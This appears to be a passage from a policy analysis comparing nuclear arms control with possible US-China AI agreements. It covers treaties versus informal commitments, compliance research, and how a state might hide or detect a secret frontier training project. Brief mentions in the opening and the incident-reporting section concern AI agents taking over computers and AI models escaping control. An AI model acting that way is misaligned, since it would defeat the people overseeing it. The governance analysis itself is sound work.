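Nuclear agreements came slowly. The partial test ban followed Hiroshima by 18 years, the NPT by almost 23, and the first limits on the superpowers' long-range missiles by almost 27. Amodei forecasts that a group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet within six to 12 months. Even if his estimate is too short by a factor of ten, negotiators would have at most a decade.

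Some of the technical work can start before governments agree on limits. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for detecting nuclear explosions. McNamara counts expert communities among the parts of nuclear history that could help with AI. Daley thinks an AI counterpart would need to test and revise its methods in short cycles because models and ways of evading controls change so quickly, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

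Nuclear diplomats also had a warning that everyone could understand. Hiroshima showed what one bomb could do to a city, and the Cuban missile crisis showed how easily leaders might use many more. AI may not produce a comparable warning before it becomes uncontrollable. The Hugging Face break-in was a warning of a sort, but it killed nobody and led to no limits on development.

A rival's progress in AI may also be harder to notice, a point that the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes by comparison with the Soviet bomb. Aircraft could detect radioactive traces of a nuclear test, but a laboratory that trains a much better model in a closed data centre releases no such traces.

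Even a terrible warning may not be enough to produce an agreement, since the Baruch Plan failed only 16 months after Hiroshima. The bombing briefly made radical ideas respectable, and within a year a plan for international ownership became the basis of official American policy. But secrecy had prevented most serious work on such a plan before the bombing, and by the time Baruch presented his plan, the superpowers were quarrelling over Eastern Europe, Iran and Soviet spies. This supports writing AI proposals before a crisis, although Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better preparation would have saved the Baruch Plan.

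### What the comparison is still good for

Nuclear history is still useful despite these differences. Hatz's review finds three uses for it that do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence and the security dilemma, provides warnings about policies that failed or would not transfer, and widens the range of proposals that people are willing to discuss.

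The concepts of nuclear diplomacy are useful as long as people check the assumptions behind them each time. Deterrence is a clear idea even where the threat behind it is weak, and comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction with its nuclear model helps to expose the weakness. The warnings also still apply, because negotiators in any field can choose an order of steps that one side cannot accept or rely on an untested technical fix. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows that a government can seriously propose international ownership of a powerful technology, but not that such a proposal can succeed.

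Hatz looked for works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, so the review is better evidence of how people use the comparison than of how often it misleads them. The comparison misleads most when people treat it as a forecast. The nuclear powers survived for decades without a full agreement, but an AI race might not allow the same delay. The NPT's wide membership also does not show that the two leading AI powers would stop themselves.

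Copying nuclear institutions directly makes sense only for certain kinds of AI. Vermeer (2024) suggests in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a nuclear-style system could suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier training meets the last two conditions today. If better algorithms put dangerous models within reach of small groups, Vermeer's advice would be to use the rules for genetic engineering as a guide instead.

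## Whether binding agreements have restrained states better than informal ones

Governments have used both treaties and informal promises to control weapons, sometimes the same weapons. If treaties have worked much better, a slow negotiation over AI may be worth the wait; otherwise, Washington and Beijing could get much of the benefit from political commitments. The record is small and mostly nuclear, but it includes both treaties and informal promises, each with and without inspectors.

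| Agreement | Legal form | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Informal | Remote monitoring only | Held for almost three years, then the Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Binding | None | The Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |
| Nuclear and missile export groups, since the 1970s and 1987 | Informal | No inspection of members | Slowed the spread of technology, with exceptions |
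| US-Soviet cuts, 1991 | Informal | None | Thousands of weapons left service, but Russia's cuts may be incomplete |
| New START, 2011–26 | Binding | Inspections until 2020, then mostly remote | Both sides stayed at or near the limits until it expired |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Close inspection | Iran kept the main limits, and the United States left in 2018 |

### Promises without inspectors

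The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. It is binding but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes to develop weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the leak until 1992.

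The United States complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had already renounced biological weapons by presidential decision in 1969, three years before the convention existed. The treaty failed to stop the Soviet Union, which still wanted them.

The nuclear test moratorium was not based on a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to announce any test beforehand. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the West did. On August 31, 1961, after secret preparations, it announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It tested dozens more that autumn, including the largest bomb in history. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but did not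 begin a major series in the atmosphere until the following April.

The moratorium on testing held among the three powers for longer than many people expected. It also gave the side that prepared in secret a head start of several months, which mattered little between two countries that already had large arsenals.

Informal promises had their greatest success in 1991. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove others from its ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The first treaty to cut the superpowers' long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate. Speed was important because the Soviet Union was collapsing, and it dissolved that December.

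Both sides wanted to get rid of many of these weapons, which were hard to guard and had lost much of their military purpose. But nobody checked the cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed them. The dispute still affects diplomacy. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior American official called Russia's numerical advantage in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage."

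The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 test, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, are also informal. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each applies them through its own export laws. The missile group's members are expected to refuse almost all sales of missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Their pressure helped end Argentina's Condor missile project, but North Korea, which never joined, kept selling missiles. Members can also bend the rules, as the nuclear group did when it exempted India in 2008. These groups have lasted because their members mostly wanted the same thing, and because American law could punish foreign companies that sold forbidden missile technology.

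### The Iran deal

Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, stockpile no more than 300 kg of it, and remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. IAEA inspectors monitored Iran's supply chain from the uranium mines to the centrifuge workshops, and repeatedly reported that Iran was staying within the main limits.

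The American government described the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments, although lawyers disagreed about whether a Security Council resolution had made parts of it binding. President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

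A treaty might have been harder to leave than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, but it was not a realistic option. It would have needed the votes of 67 senators, and 58 of the 100 voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal. This complicates comparisons of how long binding and informal agreements last, because governments often use informal agreements when domestic opposition is too strong for a treaty, and the same opposition may later bring the agreement down.

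Treaties are also vulnerable to a change of government. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, after giving the six months' notice that each required. It accused Russia of building a missile that the INF Treaty banned. That treaty had worked very well at first, when inspectors watched the superpowers destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, but its inspections ended in 2001.

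### New START and what followed

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, about 30 percent below the previous treaty's limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 in total including those in reserve. Negotiators counted the reserves to prevent breakout, in which one side stockpiles launchers and then deploys them quickly. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

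Parts of New START stopped operating at different times, which helps to separate their effects. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data, but Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the American assessment that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number in 2024 but did not engage in large-scale activity above it.

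The limits therefore survived for almost six years without inspections. This was partly because both countries could still watch each other's missiles from a distance and partly because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, both had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep the limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied, and Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. A few days later the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva said Washington had not officially announced an increase in warheads but was ready to add them quickly, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов: Позиция Вашингтона не позволила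 продлить СНВ-3* (2026) ("Gatilov: Washington's position prevented an extension of New START").

Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On November 19, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration devotes two sentences to nuclear weapons and sets no limits (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

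Ten months is too short to show that the treaty was unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but that adding warheads to its submarines would take many months. If the United States and Russia loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Russia Matters, expects Russia to keep its long-range forces fairly stable and compete in cheaper areas with fewer rules.

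The clearest loss so far is information. Without inspections and data exchanges, each side has to guess how many warheads the other's missiles carry, and military planners tend to assume the worst. This loss began when verification stopped, while the treaty was still legally in force, so the end of the legal obligation did not cause it.

### Why states choose informal agreements

Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, explains that governments choosing informal agreements give up some credibility for speed and flexibility. An informal agreement needs no ratification, so leaders can make it quickly and sometimes secretly. They can also revise it easily as circumstances change. A treaty is a more public and solemn promise, so breaking it damages a state's reputation more. Later governments are also more likely to regard it as the country's promise, not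 just the policy of the leader who made it.

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) treat legal strength as a matter of degree that depends on how binding an agreement is, how precise it is, and how much power it gives to an independent body. Stronger law makes promises more credible and helps settle disputes, but it is slower to negotiate and takes more control away from governments. Softer agreements suit states that are uncertain about the future or disagree about how much control to give up.

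The arms control record supports most of this, though the difference in speed between binding and informal agreements is smaller than it seems. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states negotiated a binding convention on reporting nuclear accidents in five months, and it took effect a month later. They could move quickly because the duty was narrow and the danger was obvious.

Revising a treaty can take much longer. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty lets its members add protocols on particular subjects. They adopted one on illicit trade in 2012, but it did not take effect until 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year, it would fall more than 700-fold in six years.

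Informal agreements can also fail without a crisis, because nobody acts on them. In 2010, the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting foreign health workers. Four years later, most of the people interviewed in four wealthy countries for *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reported no significant change in policy because of it.

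### Whether states sign only what they would have done anyway

A high rate of compliance can be misleading. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states often keep treaties because the treaties demand little. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement gives states more reason to cheat, so it needs heavier penalties.

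A hypothetical example shows how this can distort a comparison. Imagine 100 states, of which 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons. Each of the other 20 has a 20 percent chance of pursuing them in a given year, whether or not it has signed a treaty. All 80 uninterested states sign the treaty, along with five of the others.

| | States | Expected weapons programmes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 85 | 1 | 1.2% |
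| Non-members | 15 | 3 | 20% |

In this hypothetical case, non-members pursue weapons at 17 times the rate of members, even though the treaty has changed nothing. A real treaty may both attract peaceful states and restrain others, so researchers have to separate the two effects.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three reasons why a state might belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and not have the bomb. It may never have wanted the bomb. It may have wanted it but joined under pressure from allies, then found that inspections made a secret programme too difficult. Or a new government may want the bomb but hesitate to leave a treaty its predecessor signed, since expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans. Outsiders cannot easily tell these states apart, because any government that wants nuclear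 weapons has a reason to hide it.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to overcome this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

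Matching works only if the data capture what governments wanted, and some of their aims are unobserved. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unobserved factor would need a very large effect to reverse their result. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any statistical method can settle the question completely.

Economists and political scientists have had the same argument about monetary treaties. Jana von Stein (2005) argued that a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's rules mainly identified countries already willing to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that such commitments can both attract willing states and change their behaviour.

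The best evidence therefore suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has restrained some states. But it doesn't show that the treaty's legal form caused this restraint, because membership also brings inspections, access to civilian technology and the threat of sanctions. To isolate the effect of law, researchers would need a similar group of states that accepted the same inspections and penalties through a political commitment, and no such group exists.

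### Treaties in general

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) looked at treaties of every kind in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. Those 82 studies covered 53 treaties, Hoffman told Nautilus.

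Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. It found no significant overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. Of the four design features it examined, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

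The timing of the effects also complicates the case for binding law. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or its entry into force, when it becomes legally binding. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and publicly accepting a rule may matter more than the legal obligation. Governments may instead change their policies early because they expect to be bound later, in which case the law still matters.

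This is a strong reason not to expect much from a treaty alone, but it is weaker evidence about an AI treaty between two rivals. The review excluded agreements between two countries, so it did not cover New START. It also grouped very different procedures under each heading. Oversight of a human-rights treaty often means a committee reading governments' own reports, which is very different from inspectors counting missiles. Negotiators may also add strong oversight to the hardest cases, where compliance would be poor anyway.

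Trade treaties may succeed more because of retaliation than because of law. If one country raises its tariffs illegally, its partners can raise theirs, and exporters on both sides complain. States also gain from trade every year, so they have something to lose. An AI treaty could create some of the same incentives if members shared chips, research or access to useful models and could withdraw them from any member that cheated.

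Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties work better when fewer states negotiate them. This is a reason to prefer talks between the United States and China over a global conference, at least for limits on frontier AI.

### How law, detection and penalties combine

Cheating in the low-risk game from the treaty section gained a state 1.8. Let *q* be the chance that its rival catches it and *P* the penalty that follows. If the agreement is a treaty, let *L* be the additional harm to the cheat's reputation from breaking the law. The state has no reason to cheat if

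*q*(*P* + *L*) > 1.8.

For a political commitment, *L* is zero. If *P* is 1.5 and *L* is 0.5, a political commitment fails even when detection is certain, while a treaty works if the chance of detection is above 90 percent. If the chance is only 50 percent, both fail. A treaty can therefore work where a political commitment fails if detection is likely and the penalty is almost sufficient without *L*. If *q*, the chance of detection, is zero, the size of *L* does not matter, which was roughly the situation under the Biological Weapons Convention.

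The formula leaves out officials who obey the law even when nobody is watching. Government lawyers and civil servants may report an illegal programme or refuse to take part in it. They are probably more likely to do so in countries with independent courts and a free press, so a treaty may bind some parties more than others.

The table applies this reasoning to three possible agreements between the United States and China.

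| Measure | Need for a treaty | Need for verification | Need for penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI incidents | Low | Low at first | Low |
| A cap on training runs | Moderate | High | High if leaders think the danger is small |
| A long halt | High | Very high | Very high |

### Reporting incidents

An agreement to report incidents would require little of either side and could start as a political commitment. McNamara recommends a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one state takes a small step and invites its rival to match it. Washington could report a minor escape by an AI model, for example, and see whether Beijing later did the same. The 1991 cuts followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale.

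Such arrangements can survive bad relations. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both countries wanted to avoid mistaking a test for an attack, so each had its own reason to comply.

Governments are tempted to stay silent about embarrassing accidents, as Soviet officials did about Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials also said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until detectors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. An AI incident might leave nothing for other countries to detect. A precise definition of what to report, and protection for employees who report incidents themselves, would therefore each help more than a treaty. If the reporting channel proved useful, governments could make it binding later, as they did for nuclear accidents.

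### A cap on training runs

A cap would stop companies from doing something valuable, so trust and reputation would probably not be enough. Each side would need good evidence that the other was complying and a credible way to punish a breach, such as suspending chip sales. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three depend on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, and could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. The other three monitor chips directly and still need substantial research before states could rely on them.

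The Iran deal suggests that a political commitment can support inspections as close as those under a treaty. But Iran's government ran its own centrifuges, while private companies own most American AI chips. A president's promise to China would not by itself oblige those companies to obey a cap. Congress would probably have to pass a law whether or not the international agreement was binding, and that law would impose much of the constraint people expect from a treaty.

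The cap would also need frequent revision as algorithms improved. A treaty could make the duty to limit training permanent and let a technical body set the threshold, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. A political commitment could be revised even faster, but either side could use each revision to weaken it.

### A halt

A halt would be the deepest of the three agreements, because it would keep the leading companies from doing what they most want to do. It would therefore need the strongest penalties, by the reasoning of Downs and his co-authors. The test moratorium, the closest informal precedent, allowed one side to keep its promise while preparing to break it, then announce its decision a day before it acted. The other side was able to catch up within months in 1961, but a side that falls behind in AI might never catch up if the lead compounds.

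Legal form would matter most here because a halt might have to last for decades. Suppose each new American president had a 10 percent chance of leaving a political commitment. If five elections in a row each brought in a new president, and China stayed in, the commitment would have a 59 percent chance of surviving. A treaty that halved the risk under each president would raise that chance to 77 percent. The gain is worth having, but the fate of earlier arms treaties suggests that even ratification by the Senate would not make a halt secure.

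A notice period could help more than an agreement's legal status as a treaty. A year's notice would give other governments time to try to change a departing member's mind or prepare for its exit, provided that it stayed within the limits until the year was up. The draft treaty also requires a departing state to disable its large clusters first, which would protect much better against breakout. But a state determined to leave might ignore that condition too, and the outcome would then depend on how quickly its rivals noticed and what they were prepared to do.

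## Whether a state could hide a frontier AI project

Other governments could respond to a secret AI project only if they found it in time. Under an agreement, each state would first declare its AI chips and data centres, which inspectors could then monitor. Inspectors could not monitor hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centres that the owner has not declared and inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. The eight proposals they compared focus less on this than on monitoring known sites.

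### What a data centre looks like from above

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre usually needs cooling equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Epoch AI often learns of a site from news reports, permits or company statements, then confirms it with commercial satellite images.

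The same images give a fair estimate of a site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The method also works in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of up to 286 MW and about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

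Nobody was hiding the Huawei site, however. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. They also reveal little about what happens inside a finished building. Some large data centres are hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

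Public researchers have located a growing share of the world's AI computing power. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited an Epoch AI figure of 15 percent. By December 3, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the database focuses on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

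### The 10-megawatt line

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) are detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, sites become much harder to detect because their cooling equipment starts to look ordinary.

| Site size | Power | What a satellite image would show |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
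| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample contained none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

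Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising a data centre in a test image. If a program examined 100,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent sites to rule out. They would need other evidence to decide which ones to visit.

### Electricity and trade records

Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while data centres run at a high, steady load, so power records can help narrow a search. In the example above, if a check of power records also wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first test, only ten ordinary buildings would fail both tests.

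Real power records are harder to interpret. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A small AI cluster drawing 0.1 MW would not stand out among millions of businesses. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation or a way to obtain its records secretly, and those records might not show a site with its own generators.

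*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments look for unusual hardware purchases and compare financial records with customs data. As an example of how this might work, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in corresponding exports. At the hardware prices in the MIRI draft treaty, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The discrepancy does not prove smuggling, since two countries can record the same shipment differently, but it gives investigators a trade route to examine.

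### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, but a training cluster's most distinctive traffic passes between its own chips and never reaches the public internet. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration from cooling equipment, even at an underground site. These sensors have to be near the equipment, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

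People may be the best source of information about small sites. A secret project needs engineers, builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. If each person who knew about a site had a 1 percent chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 18 percent for a group of 20 and 87 percent for a group of 200. Baker and colleagues note that splitting training across many small clusters would weaken satellite surveillance, but that whistleblower programmes could still work.

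Rewards can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2018, the commission awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. An AI agreement could offer similar payments, in addition to the asylum that the MIRI draft promises.

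A government can do much more than a bank to keep its employees quiet. It can choose loyal staff, watch their communications and threaten their relatives. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its full scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that employees do not have to find a safe way to contact inspectors. But inspectors can only interview people they know about, and a state might not disclose the staff of a secret site.

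### Chips whose owners are unknown

Another way to look for hidden capacity is to add up all the chips that manufacturers have sold and see how many are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts in H100-equivalents, however, so the number of physical chips is different. Five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

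Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is very rough. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction of an error that had inflated the "Other" category by about 1 million, as much as the whole estimated remainder.

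Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is or who uses it. A cloud company may own chips in a dozen countries and rent them to customers whose names it keeps secret.

Smuggling gives the best indication of how many chips can disappear from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The smuggling may be continuing with newer hardware. In late November, *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* (Haslam, 2026) reported that equipment from a more advanced Nvidia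 generation than the H100 had been found in a Chinese data centre.

These chips are probably spread among many buyers, most of whom want them for ordinary business. But declaring them when an agreement took effect would mean admitting to a breach of American export law, and some owners might keep quiet for that reason alone. Inspectors would struggle to tell these owners from a government preparing to cheat. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would remove one innocent motive for hiding them.

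### Deliberate concealment

A state could disguise a data centre, put it underground or supply its power independently. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. They stress how uncertain this judgement is, since there is little open research on what a determined government could do.

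Hiding a data centre large enough for frontier AI on the seabed looks impractical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents there. Power and cooling would be manageable, but large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Construction and maintenance would also need specialised ships, which satellites can track. Teague and colleagues judge that hiding a project underwater would be much harder than hiding one on land.

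### Which limits a search could enforce

Detection limits refer to the size of a site, while many proposed treaties limit the total compute used in a training run. The connection between them is time. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so the number of seconds a run takes is

total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

For 1,000 chips and 10^24 operations, this comes to 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table gives results for larger sites and higher limits.

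| Size of training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A cheat would need about 80,000 H100s to exceed 10^27 operations within a year. A site of that size would draw about 80 MW, so other governments would have a good chance of finding it even if its owner tried to hide it. A limit of 10^27, as in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal, is therefore the easiest to enforce by searching for sites.

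Cheating in the same way on a 10^26 limit would take about 8,000 H100s, close to the 10 MW line. Satellites might catch a careless violation of that size but could miss a careful one. Stricter limits are harder to police because breaking them takes fewer chips. Breaking the 10^25 limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention would take only 800, and breaking the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would take only 80, which would fit in a shipping container. Searching for buildings could not reliably enforce either limit, so the MIRI draft depends on registering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and tracking the chips themselves.

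These times could be shorter. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, a less precise format in which an H100 can perform almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second. If developers achieved 40 percent of that speed, all the times in the table would fall by about half.

### Better algorithms and scattered training

Any line between detectable and undetectable projects will move. Suppose training a dangerous model now requires 80,000 H100s running for a year. If compute needs keep falling threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, the number would fall to 10,000 in just under two years and to 1,000 in four. Satellites could probably find such a project in 2026, but by 2030 its cooling equipment would look like a hospital's.

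The decline might be faster. Within nine months, Kimi K2 Thinking matched Grok 3 with a small fraction of the compute. Two models from different companies are not enough to establish a trend, since xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. But if compute needs fell tenfold each year, the project in this example would need 10,000 H100s after 11 months.

Hardware improvements have a similar effect, because satellite images and power records indicate how much electricity a site uses, not how much computing it does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After four years at that rate, a 10 MW site with the newest chips would hold about 65,000 H100-equivalents. But a cheat would need to obtain new chips to benefit from this, whereas better algorithms can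 run on old ones.

Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. Chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so companies have put them close together, but newer methods need less communication. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that watching only the largest sites would give cheats a reason to spread their chips across smaller ones. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten listed training across several sites among the trends that make limits harder to maintain, though they did not estimate how fast it is advancing.

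Splitting a project across many sites can also make it easier to discover. Suppose a single site with 100,000 chips has a 90 percent chance of being discovered. If inspectors discover each site independently, splitting the project into 100 sites lowers the risk of discovery only if each site's chance is below about 2.3 percent. At 5 percent each, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. A hundred sites also need more technicians, deliveries and network connections, so there are more ways for word to leak. Splitting a project therefore helps hide it most when each site is too small to stand out and needs few people.

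### Tracking new chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart reply that governments should mainly track chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, and training requires these chips wherever it takes place. If inspectors recorded each new chip at the factory and tracked it to a declared data centre, hidden sites could not get new chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's reasoning, inspectors would then need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began, and anything they missed would be limited to chips made before then.

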